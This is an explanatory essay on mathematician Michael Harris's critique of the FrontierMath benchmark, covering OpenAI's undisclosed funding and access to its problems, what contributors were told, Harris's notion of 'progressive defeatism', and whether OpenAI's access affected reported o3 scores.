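# Michael Harris's critique of FrontierMath and OpenAI's role in it

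## How FrontierMath was built and what its contributors were told

Michael Harris is a mathematician at Columbia University who writes *Silicon Reckoner*, a newsletter about mathematics and artificial intelligence. In an August 2025 essay, *More thoughts on benchmarks*, he objects that colleagues have helped design tests of AI "to industry specifications" instead of tests of interest to mathematics itself. He names no particular test, so the link to FrontierMath is an inference, but FrontierMath fits the description well. It is a set of hard mathematics problems that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had commissioned the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

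### How a problem works

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. By late 2024 the standard mathematical benchmarks had become too easy for the best models, which scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two widely used sets of school and competition problems. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a replacement with hundreds of problems that would typically take a specialist hours or days each. None of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

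Each FrontierMath problem had to be new and unpublished, because a model that solves a published problem may only be remembering a solution from its training text. The answer had to be something a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%, which is why many of the answers are very large numbers or complicated objects.

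Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current test procedure. A model can reason at length, run Python code and look at the results before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none if the answer is wrong, however good the reasoning, or if it reaches the length limit before submitting.

One of the public samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* illustrates this. It concerns the remainders left when powers of 2 and 3 are divided by a prime number. For the prime 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 1, reaching 1 in three steps, while the powers of 3 take six steps (3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1). Number theorists call these step counts the "orders" of 2 and 3 modulo 7. The order of 3 is larger at 7, but the order of 2 is larger at 11, 10 against 5. The task is, in effect, to calculate the share of all primes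 for which the order of 2 is larger, to seven decimal places.

Counting cases by computer is impractical because the error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of primes, so seven correct digits would take tens of trillions of primes. The published solution instead uses the fact that the order of 2 modulo a prime $p$ always divides $p-1$, so it equals $(p-1)/a$ for some whole number $a$. Likewise, the order of 3 equals $(p-1)/b$ for some whole number $b$. The order of 2 is larger exactly when $a < b$, so the solver finds the share of primes for each pair $(a, b)$ and adds the shares for all pairs with $a < b$.

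The hard part is getting those shares right. The natural guess treats certain divisibility conditions as independent of one another, and this is almost correct. It fails at the primes 2 and 3, because of relations between square roots and roots of unity that a solver has to know about and correct for. After that a program does the adding, with $a$ running up to 100,000, and a separate argument proves that everything left out changes the total by at most 0.000000025. (The official statement also contains a technical cut-off. Without it the solution would depend on a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had proved when the problem was written.)

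### What the format leaves out

The grading program checks only one integer. Two of the four steps in that published solution only prove that the leftover terms are small. A solver could skip both, add terms until the digits stopped changing, and get full marks for the result.

In the blog post *FrontierMath* (vEnhance 2024), Evan Chen, a coordinator who grades proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad, defended asking for short answers instead of proofs. Chen wrote that olympiad setters want problems that need a creative idea, little calculation once the idea is found, and no specialist knowledge. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement but reverses the other two, because an AI model has a computer and a vast amount of knowledge to draw on. This makes short answers workable, whereas at an olympiad the answer, if there is one, is often easy to guess and hard to prove. The solver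 has to write an algorithm instead of a proof. Chen granted that this is "not a perfect replacement", but added that the organizers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answers a solver might guess from a pattern.

So a high score is decent evidence that a model can reach a correct result on an unfamiliar problem, but much weaker evidence that it could convince a mathematician the result is true.

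The format also restricts what contributors can ask. A FrontierMath question must have a definite answer that its author already knows, whereas much research consists of trying to prove general statements or work out what the right statement would be. For the sample problem, mathematicians already knew that the share of primes in question is greater than zero, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had computed its digits, which is the reason Epoch AI's write-up gives for calling the problem original. The calculation involves real number theory, but it's hard to see why anyone would want the seventh decimal place except to have an answer that a program could mark.

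The problems proved harder to check than the first announcement suggested. Expert reviewers went over every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the rate in other major benchmarks. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on June 12, 2026, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the set. That left 295 problems in the base set, called Tiers 1–3, and 43 in Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025. Only twelve of the 338 are public. Keeping the rest private keeps their solutions out of training data, but it also means that far fewer readers can catch mistakes.

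### The terms of work

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, Elliot Glazer, who became the project's lead mathematician, was hired in September 2024, only two months before the launch.

Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were instructed not to email the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf, where mathematicians write papers together. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the agreements covered only the secrecy of the problems. They did not disclose who else would have access to the problems.

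Contributors' pay is known only secondhand. In January 2025 a reader of LessWrong, a forum whose topics include AI risk, quoted job postings that seemed to be for FrontierMath. They offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and full-time contributors could also get $2,000 a month. The reader estimated from this that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The actual figure isn't public. Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives dollar amounts for most of the institute's large donations but lists the OpenAI contract without one.

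### How OpenAI's role came out

Epoch AI posted the first version of its FrontierMath paper on November 7, 2024, and announced the benchmark the next day. None of the paper's first four versions acknowledged any support from OpenAI.

On December 20 OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. (A later section discusses how far OpenAI's access bears on that number.) Hours before the presentation, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper with one new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, publicly thanked OpenAI the same day. Readers could not tell from the acknowledgment whether "support" meant money, advice or computing time, or that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

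The rest became public because a contractor who had worked on the dataset complained on LessWrong in January 2025. Posting as Meemi, the contractor wrote that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, either while they were writing problems or on the day of the o3 announcement. Meemi believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know about it, and that most contributors had assumed the problems and answers would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the test. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI held the problems and answers.

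Besiroglu apologized in the comments and confirmed the funding and that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, Besiroglu wrote that "we should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent", above all toward the mathematicians creating the problems. By January 21 the story had reached the business press. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called on OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch AI. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

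### The contract

Epoch AI then set out the terms of the deal in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, so the account that follows is one party's.

An investor, Nat Friedman, paid for an early pilot. OpenAI later commissioned the 300 problems that made up the core of the benchmark, and it owns them. Epoch AI calls this typical of commissioned work, which is surely true contractually, but it's less typical of a benchmark that the public took to be an independent measure.

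As the owner, OpenAI had access to both the problem statements and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test itself as often as it liked, while competitors such as Google and Anthropic could only learn their models' scores from Epoch AI.

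The one planned exception was a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing. OpenAI would own these too, but would receive only the statements and not the solutions, so that somebody could test models against answers no developer had seen. Besiroglu's apology had already described, in the present tense, a set that OpenAI had not seen as the safeguard that allowed independent checking. Glazer was more careful that same week and said that Epoch AI was still developing such a set. The safeguard was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced its o3 score, and the plan was to withhold only the solutions.

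Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI concedes that even then it did not explain the ownership and data access.

Many outsiders cared most about OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath, which was not in writing. Meyer reports that Besiroglu called it "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training", and Epoch AI's list of contract terms does not include it. Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure them much either, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it, and developers sometimes train on test material without noticing.

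### What Epoch AI could have told its contributors

Besiroglu's apology is not easy to reconcile with Epoch AI's later clarification. In the apology, Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In the clarification, Epoch AI wrote that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

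The contract may have barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but left it free to mention an unnamed AI company. Besiroglu's apology supports that reading, because it says Epoch AI told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, about funding from an AI lab it didn't name. If so, the contract excuses much less than the apology implied. It explains why nobody heard the name OpenAI, but not why many contributors never heard that an AI company was paying. Nothing Epoch AI has published makes clear whether this was a decision or carelessness. Carelessness is entirely possible, since a few people were negotiating and others were recruiting.

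In its clarification, Epoch AI does not say whether it could have told contributors that the sponsor would own the problems and read the solutions. For some of them, this mattered more than the money. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in January 2025 that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had confirmed they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most said they were not sure they would have contributed had they known.

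The six contributors in Hong's report are at most a tenth of the people involved, and being "not sure" they would have taken part is weaker than saying they would have refused. Epoch AI has admitted that many contributors were unaware of the details, so Hong's account of what they knew is hardly in dispute. What they would have done had they known is harder to establish after the fact, and at least one contributor remembers things differently. In the comments under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, this mathematician wrote that an industry sponsor was clear from the start "reading between the lines", with OpenAI the obvious guess. The same person had doubts about helping to make AI more capable and drafted an email withdrawing from the project, but never sent it and later judged that staying had been right.

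That account helps Epoch AI less than it might seem to, because a contributor who had to infer the sponsor from hints could weigh the matter only by guessing correctly. Others apparently guessed wrong or never wondered, and they had practical reasons to want the facts. Some worried about speeding up AI development and would have wanted to know that a leading developer could use their problems whenever it liked. Meemi also argued that people will often work for less money for a nonprofit they think is funded by charity than they would for OpenAI.

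### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised that future contributors would be able to see, before they agreed to take part, who was paying and who would have access to the data. It also said that it was contacting existing contributors individually. The benchmark's pages now disclose OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the set. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems and remains a customer. Epoch AI lists two further engagements with the company for 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data.

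Epoch AI's newer collection, *Open Problems*, has different terms. Its questions had no known solution when Epoch AI posted them, so there was no answer key for a sponsor to hold. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the work, and Epoch AI alone owns the collection. Each problem has a program that checks proposed solutions, and Epoch AI will sell access to these programs to anyone who asks, though OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

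## Harris's objection to mathematicians working for the AI industry

Harris wrote about the FrontierMath affair while it was still in the news. On January 26, in *Open open benchmarks*, a discussion thread for users of the proof-checking language Lean, Ericson (2025) linked to a *Silicon Reckoner* post with "frontier math scandal" in its address. The argument below comes mainly from two other essays, from December 2024 and August 2025, in which Harris names neither FrontierMath nor Epoch AI. There he asks more broadly why mathematicians work for AI companies at all, and why so many of them talk as though they had no choice.

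### Technology that "advances"

*Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* (Harris, 2024) responds to an article by Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao had written that software should be able to take over pages of routine calculation "as technology advances". Harris italicized those three words and complained that Tao was writing "as if the technology were a self-driving tank or bulldozer", when people in the boardrooms and laboratories of Silicon Valley decide what to build. Venture capital and government contracts sustain the industry, and in Harris's account its main aims are an enormous return on investment and a good position in a future automated arms race.

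The phrasing matters because mathematicians can only forecast and adapt if technology advances by itself, but if people are making decisions, mathematicians can ask who those people are and what they want, and can decline to help. As an example of a decision mathematicians could make themselves, Harris said that if he oversaw grant applications, he would require any proposal to mechanize mathematics to carry energy, water and carbon ratings, like those on a new appliance.

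Harris also distrusts Tao's hopes for very large collaborations. Tao imagines a "project manager" breaking a proof into pieces, which contributors work on without needing to understand the whole. A proof checker confirms each piece, so nobody has to trust a stranger's mathematics. Tao thinks this could open research to people without advanced training. Harris thinks the history of automation suggests the opposite. His example is Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer who had logarithm tables calculated by a pyramid of workers, most of whom only added and subtracted. De Prony remarked that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest errors, and the computing pioneer Charles Babbage liked to repeat the remark. Harris also cites Matteo Pasquinelli's history of automation, which he reads as describing a largely successful effort to take control of production from the people who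 operate machines and give it to the machines' owners.

This is a shaky argument about proof checking. Lean is free software, and in the thread that Ericson started, Joseph Myers described work on its shared library as a hybrid of open-source development, research and teaching, which is very different from de Prony's workshop. The comparison arguably suits a commissioned benchmark better, although Harris doesn't apply it to one. A contributor to FrontierMath supplied one piece of a collection that a company owned, and had no say in what the company did with it.

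Harris reports that Tao, in a London lecture, acknowledged that academics cannot compete with private companies on the biggest models and suggested that public money could pay for smaller ones that would run in a laboratory. Harris liked the suggestion but was disappointed that Tao didn't ask how society might be organized so that academics could compete.

Twenty months later, Harris made the same complaint in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), describing a "uniform tendency to treat AI as a natural phenomenon" in the AI discussions at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He had thought of stipulating that nobody may translate his future papers into a proof-checking language. He knew he couldn't enforce this, but he wanted to show that "human decisions about the future of mathematics are at least conceivable". Tom Hales, a mathematician who has long worked on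 computer-checked proof, told him this was irresponsible because it set a bad example when unverified software can have catastrophic bugs.

### The questions at Fort Collins

An algebraic geometry conference in Fort Collins, Colorado, prompted Harris's August 2025 essay, subtitled "On progressive defeatism and its implications". The conference series began in 1964 and now meets once a decade. Harris opened by joking that there might be no point in algebraic geometers meeting again in 2035, because Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had just described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would rival the best human minds within three to six years and far surpass them within ten.

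Over four days Harris learned that "more than a few" of the colleagues there had worked directly with the companies behind this consensus. A few had helped design benchmarks to the industry's specifications. He contrasted these benchmarks with problems that might interest mathematicians for their own sake. Nothing connects these colleagues with FrontierMath.

None of the mathematicians struck Harris as an ideologue, so he asked them what they thought they were doing. One was interested in "seeing how the sausage is made". Another called the arrival of AI in mathematics a "bulldozer" and suggested that it was better to claim a place on top than to stand in its path. This colleague meant the image seriously, though Harris had used it eight months earlier to make fun of the idea that technology drives itself.

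Harris named this attitude "progressive defeatism". It is defeatist because the people who hold it believe that nobody can avoid the future, however unpleasant it looks, and that everyone had better make peace with it. It is progressive because they think a strategic retreat gives them the best chance of saving some fragments of the values they share. It bothers Harris that they cooperate with a project they don't much like for the sake of the things it threatens, rather than out of cynicism or enthusiasm.

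Harris compared the reasoning he heard at Fort Collins to that of his own university, Columbia. In July 2025, Columbia had signed an agreement with the federal government to recover frozen research funding, and its acting president defended the deal by invoking an "unwavering commitment to the mission, values, and future" of the university. Harris wrote that Columbia's administration and trustees would easily win a prize for progressive defeatism if there were one, but he declined to argue about whether the decision was right.

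The mathematicians have less of an excuse than Columbia, which was under pressure with a great deal of money at stake. Nobody was threatening mathematicians who turned down consulting jobs. But Columbia's decision to sign determined what happened to the university, whereas one mathematician's refusal has almost no effect because a company can ask somebody else. One can accept this without being defeatist about what mathematicians could do together.

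The evidence from Fort Collins is also thin. It consists of a few conversations and two quoted answers. Harris acknowledged in a footnote that colleagues who knew his newsletter may have hidden a real enthusiasm for the technology to avoid a harangue, though he promised he would not have delivered one. Only the bulldozer answer really fits the diagnosis. The other answer, about wanting to see how the sausage is made, expresses curiosity, and a curious person might have taken the job even if the future of AI were undecided.

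Still, the attitude certainly exists among people with no reason to hide anything from Harris. In a 2026 passage that Harris quotes, the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers concluded that "the best we can do is probably to face up to the changes" being thrust on mathematicians, while maximizing the benefits and minimizing the damage. This position could serve as a definition of progressive defeatism, although Harris doesn't call it that.

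Gowers has good reason to expect the changes. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) reports that he helped to verify one of OpenAI's proofs and thinks humans will find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems, even if the models stop improving. So "bulldozer" was a fair word for what was coming. Harris can accept this because his argument never depended on the technology failing. He denies that the technology arrives by itself and that people have no say in who controls it.

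A prominent position in the AI industry is worth having only if the mathematician who holds it can influence the industry's direction. The FrontierMath episode gives little reason to expect such influence, since Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. However, a contractor on the dataset made the arrangement public, and a mathematician who had stayed away from the project would have had nothing to report.

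Harris was less persuasive on what to do instead. Alternatives were easy to find, he wrote, for anyone who made the effort, but the one he pointed to was a forum called "The AI We Deserve". In its pages, Boston Review (2024) had described power over generative AI as concentrated in a few companies, which is a diagnosis that Harris shares and not a plan. He was still "waiting impatiently" for mathematicians to produce a vision of their own. (He had by then published a list of test problems, and in 2026 he helped to write the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics. Both belong to a later section.)

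### Being misled and being useful

People were angry about FrontierMath for different reasons. In the thread started by Ericson, Jason Rute, an AI researcher who works on theorem proving, asked whether they were most offended by the secrecy, OpenAI's power, a suspicion that OpenAI had cheated, advertising that made the problems sound harder than they were, or the silence toward the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

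Most of these complaints are about people being misled, and disclosure prevents such complaints, at least in the future. If Epoch AI had told every contributor at the start that OpenAI would own the problems and read the solutions, the six mathematicians in Carina Hong's report would already have known, and anyone who objected could have declined.

In the August essay, Harris objects instead to the work because of the companies it serves. Disclosure would not resolve this objection, since the work serves the same companies whether or not the mathematician has read the contract. He never suggests that anyone had deceived his colleagues at Fort Collins, who knew they were working for the industry and could give him their reasons.

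Mathematicians' work gives the companies a way to measure their models, and it gives them publicity. In February 2026, in his introduction to Kolda's guest post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Harris wrote that results on the International Mathematical Olympiad and other "supposedly representative benchmark tests" had for years brought the industry favorable coverage and supported exaggerated predictions. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, explained to Allison why mathematics is such effective publicity. In his paraphrase, the companies argue that mathematics is the hardest intellectual work there is, so an AI that has solved it can solve everything. Grochow added that the models do now produce real, new mathematics, so a critic can dispute how useful they are but can't dismiss them.

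Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, unwittingly became part of such a pitch. When FrontierMath came out, he told the journal *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset, it was "game over for mathematicians". A few weeks later OpenAI announced a score of 25%. Once the funding was public, Buzzard wrote in Ericson's thread that it sickened him to have been "tricked" into the remark, and that it had all been "just a publicity stunt". Three hours later he had calmed down, said he wasn't looking for an apology and called it "kind of funny". "Stunt" is too strong for a benchmark that many people worked hard on. But Buzzard's experience shows that a mathematician can be useful to a company without being paid by it, because his endorsement of the test's difficulty made OpenAI's score more impressive.

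It is hard to separate the two complaints in his case, because he might have spoken more carefully if he had known who was paying. Cases of mathematicians who did know would be a clearer test.

### The Berkeley meeting

In May 2025, Epoch AI brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend because it was making slow progress collecting problems for Tier 4, the harder set that OpenAI had also commissioned. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* gives the fullest account. The participants worked in groups of six to devise problems that they could solve but o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, could not. Whoever wrote a problem that the model failed to solve earned $7,500 for it. To keep the problems out of training data, participants signed a nondisclosure agreement that allowed them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal.

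By the end they had ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. At the advertised rate, that comes to $75,000 among thirty people, though Scientific American does not report what Epoch AI paid.

The mathematicians at the Berkeley meeting very probably knew about OpenAI's involvement. Its funding of FrontierMath had been in the press since January, and Epoch AI had promised to be open about it with new contributors. They also spent the weekend typing questions into an OpenAI model, so they must have left knowing that the AI industry had an interest in the results. It's less certain that they all understood the terms on which OpenAI would own the problems, because Scientific American doesn't report what the invitations disclosed.

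The complaint that Epoch AI misled its contributors mostly does not apply to the meeting, but Harris's complaint still does. The meeting was a very literal case of designing a test to industry specifications. An author earned the reward if a particular company's product failed, whether or not any mathematician wanted to know the answer.

"Intrinsic interest" is arguably an imprecise standard. Thomas Bloom, who helped choose the unsolved problems for a later Epoch AI collection, wrote in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that being "of interest to at least some mathematicians" was the best one could realistically hope for, because tastes differ so widely. But this is a weak defense of the Berkeley problems, because the payment rule didn't require them to interest any mathematicians.

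De Prony's pyramid, by contrast, is a poor comparison for the Berkeley meeting. Epoch AI wanted leading specialists for their most specialized knowledge and offered to pay them well for it. If Harris is right that this work takes control away from mathematicians, it does so through ownership and publicity, not by reducing them to clerks.

The meeting received considerable publicity. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, a leader and judge there, told Scientific American that colleagues had said the models were "approaching mathematical genius". The magazine disclosed that Ono was also a freelance consultant for Epoch AI. Ono also said that o4-mini had solved, in about ten minutes, a problem that experts would recognize as an open question suitable for a PhD. This is hard to reconcile with the format, since a FrontierMath problem needs an answer that its author already knows. Perhaps the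 general question was open and Ono had worked out a special case. The article carried no correction or clarification in September 2026.

In *Empire of AI, an appreciation*, a July 2025 review of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Harris wrote that "recent reports on mathematicians' interaction with such models" had made anger more urgent. He had just been reading Hao's chapters on the environmental and social harm caused by training the models. Judging by the timing, he may have meant the coverage of Berkeley.

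### What contributors and their defenders reply

Lionel Levine, a FrontierMath contributor, guessed who the sponsor was and nearly withdrew. He had judged that his other research struck a better balance between making AI safer and making it more capable. He wrote that staying was worthwhile because it was "a good learning experience" to work on something with a direct impact, "even if the sign of the impact is ambiguous".

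Harris would probably recognize the sausage-maker's curiosity in that. But the experience also convinced Levine that benchmarks have a large effect on the field, and he began thinking about benchmarks for his main research area, how AI systems are disposed to behave. He also wrote that "proximity to power is confusing" and that it was better to start wrestling with the confusion while the stakes were low. He is betting that taking part teaches a person how to do something better later, which is not defeatism. Whether he is right depends on what he and people like him go on to build.

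Others defend the benchmark for what it tells the public. Epoch AI describes its mission as helping the AI community and the public understand and measure what AI can do, and says that it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. Rute made the argument more concretely in Ericson's thread. He thought the critics were being far too hard on Epoch AI, which had made "a huge mistake" and was sincerely trying to fix it, and he wanted more benchmarks of every kind. Google, he pointed out, already had two in-house mathematics tests that it showed to nobody. (He also pointed out that as an AI researcher he had conflicts of interest.)

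That comparison is partly persuasive. If mathematicians refuse to write tests for the industry, companies will still test their models and publish the results that suit them. It is better to have an outside institute run every company's models on the same problems. But that doesn't mean an AI developer has to own the problems. Rute mentioned that the trading firm XTX was paying mathematicians for similar benchmarks and had put $9 million into a grant fund for such work.

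Another reply is that Harris overrates what mathematicians contribute. In the summer of 2026 he suggested that they were deeply involved in training the models and that industrial secrecy hid how deeply. Tony Feng, a mathematician who has trained models, answered in a private message that Harris printed in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. Feng wrote that most academics who collaborate with AI companies are "merely providing feedback on the models" or working on side projects for fun, and that his own training work had not involved passing on any of his expertise. Outsiders can't check this, which was Harris's point about secrecy. If Feng is right, though, individual mathematicians have less reason to feel guilty but also less bargaining power with the companies.

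Jacob Tsimerman has gone much further in trying to work from within the AI industry. Allison reports that Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and a few hours later announced a move to OpenAI to work on safety. Tsimerman has written at length about the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Although nobody was misled about the employer, one mathematics professor, speaking off the record, reacted with an obscenity.

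### The objection that a good benchmark is the problem

In *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, the mathematician Jason Polak condemns the benchmark, arguing that a rigorous test gives AI researchers an attractive target and so leads them to build more capable systems. He considers those systems so dangerous that he wants all AI development banned, including academic programs in machine learning, and he accuses the contributors of "a complete lack of wisdom". His objections have little to do with who paid for the benchmark.

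Polak and Harris both resent the industry's hold over the technology, but they would disagree about what makes a benchmark bad. If mathematicians assembled a set of deep problems they cared about, without any company's money, Harris would have much less to object to, and he has tried something like it himself. Polak would consider it at least as harmful as FrontierMath, because a better test drives more progress. Levine's hesitation was closer to Polak's worry than to Harris's, and Levine's conclusion that benchmarks matter a great deal supports Polak's premise, but not the ban.

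Polak also rejects the defense that the public needs to know what AI can do. In Polak's view, the industry studies AI to make it just safe enough for people to accept, and tests like FrontierMath support the sort of regulation that helps large corporations work AI further into daily life. If that's right, better public knowledge isn't a benefit to weigh against the harm, because it helps lead people to accept the technology.

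## Whether OpenAI's access affected the scores

FrontierMath can show the public what AI is able to do, as its defenders hope, only if people can trust the scores. Harris's complaint about whom the work serves would stand even if every score were accurate. But many critics in January 2025 worried more narrowly that OpenAI had scored higher because it could see the problems.

### What a company can do with a test it can read

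The crudest abuse would be to train a model on the test so that it repeats memorized answers. OpenAI verbally promised Epoch AI not to do this.

A developer can also use the problems to choose between models without training on them. Developers produce many versions of a model, with different sizes, training methods and stopping points. If researchers run each version on FrontierMath and keep the one with the best score, they have kept the promise not to train on the problems, but the benchmark has still influenced the model's development. One commenter on Meemi's LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that most of the benefit comes from this kind of use, because a lab that can test small experimental models whenever it likes can learn which changes work, rather than only how well each finished model scores. Another commenter thought the written solutions could help OpenAI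 check methods for grading a model's reasoning, also without training on them.

Finally, OpenAI can run the test itself. It then chooses the model version, the amount of computing and when to announce the result, and outsiders can't repeat the run. The promise not to train on the problems doesn't cover this either.

OpenAI denied training on the problems, and Nat McAleese, a researcher there, also wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The timing makes this plausible for o3, since work on the problems began only around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3's score that December. The denial doesn't cover later models, and OpenAI has now had the problems for about two years.

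### The o3 and o3-mini scores

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, announced the o3 result on a livestream. According to BusinessGhana, he said that every other model scored below 2%, and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, so OpenAI let o3 reason for a very long time, make many attempts, or both. OpenAI's chart also showed a second score for o3, below 10%, but news reports gave the 25% figure.

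A month later Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote on Reddit that the institute had not yet verified the figure, because the held-out problems it needed weren't ready. He believed that the score was legitimate, that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and that it had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances". But he added, in a remark that The Decoder quotes, that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model itself.

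Doubts grew with the next model, o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it reasoned at length and used Python, but called the numbers provisional. Epoch AI tested the public version at the same reasoning setting and got 11%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have allowed more computation or used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

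The change of problems can't explain much of the gap by itself. Epoch AI's 11% comes to about 32 problems out of 290. Even if all 32 had been among OpenAI's 180, they would make up only 18% of that set, short of OpenAI's 32%. Python probably doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI's procedure also lets models run code.

The amount of computing OpenAI used is a more likely explanation for its high score. Glazer read the reasoning from that run and described it as extremely long, with the model arguing with itself, catching mistakes and backtracking until it was confident. A model reciting a memorized answer would have little need to do that. Epoch AI's own limits on how much text a model could read and write per problem were tight at the time. In November 2025 it raised them tenfold, to a million tokens (word fragments), because models kept running out.

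Epoch AI published its result for the released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported a score of about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced. But OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the released version was cheaper to run and better suited to everyday use than the December demonstration version. Epoch AI's 10% was close to the lower score on OpenAI's December chart, so OpenAI had disclosed what o3 could do with less computing. However, customers could not reproduce the higher score it had publicized with the model it released.

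Epoch AI's test did not settle OpenAI's December claim that o3 scored 25%. Some version of o3, with enough computing, probably did solve that many problems. OpenAI's access mattered mainly because it let the company produce and publicize that score before anyone else could examine it.

### Romer's criticism

The economist Paul Romer thought Glazer's trust was naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, written in January 2025, Romer argued that Glazer was applying the norms of science, where a researcher caught lying about a result loses a career. In Romer's view, a technology company competing to dominate a market only needs people to believe a false claim until rivals can no longer catch up, because customers will then have no alternative when the truth comes out.

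Romer also called the planned held-out set an illusion. He pointed out that OpenAI would have the statements of those 50 problems and could pay mathematicians, perhaps even those who wrote the problems, to solve them. He compared this to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions in advance and hires help with the answers. He predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently.

Harris was right about the incentive. The 25% score had brought OpenAI a month of publicity before Glazer said publicly that nobody had checked it. Harris was also right that withholding only the solutions guards against carelessness but not deliberate cheating. The job postings that seemed to be for FrontierMath offered at most $1,000 per problem, and at that rate 50 solutions would cost OpenAI $50,000.

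But Romer offered no evidence that the score was false beyond an incentive to lie, which doesn't show that anyone lied. His prediction also held up poorly, because Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI released and published a result that embarrassed its sponsor.

### What the held-out problems can show

If a model has memorized the solutions OpenAI has, it should do much better on those problems than on problems whose solutions OpenAI never had. An early check on Tier 4 found no sign of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and that five of them were among the 20 held-out problems in a set of 48. By chance, about three of the eight would be held-out problems.

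A fuller comparison came in 2026, in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. With the published set sizes, the percentages for each group correspond to these counts:

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out | What OpenAI had of the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | Statements only |
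| Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | Nothing |

The Tiers 1–3 result looks a little suspicious, with a gap of about 10 percentage points in favor of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. But 53 problems is a small sample. The model solved half of all 290, so if access made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{237} + \tfrac{1}{53}\right)} \approx 0.076,$$

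or 7.6 points. The observed gap is 1.4 times that, and chance produces one at least as large, in one direction or the other, roughly one time in five.

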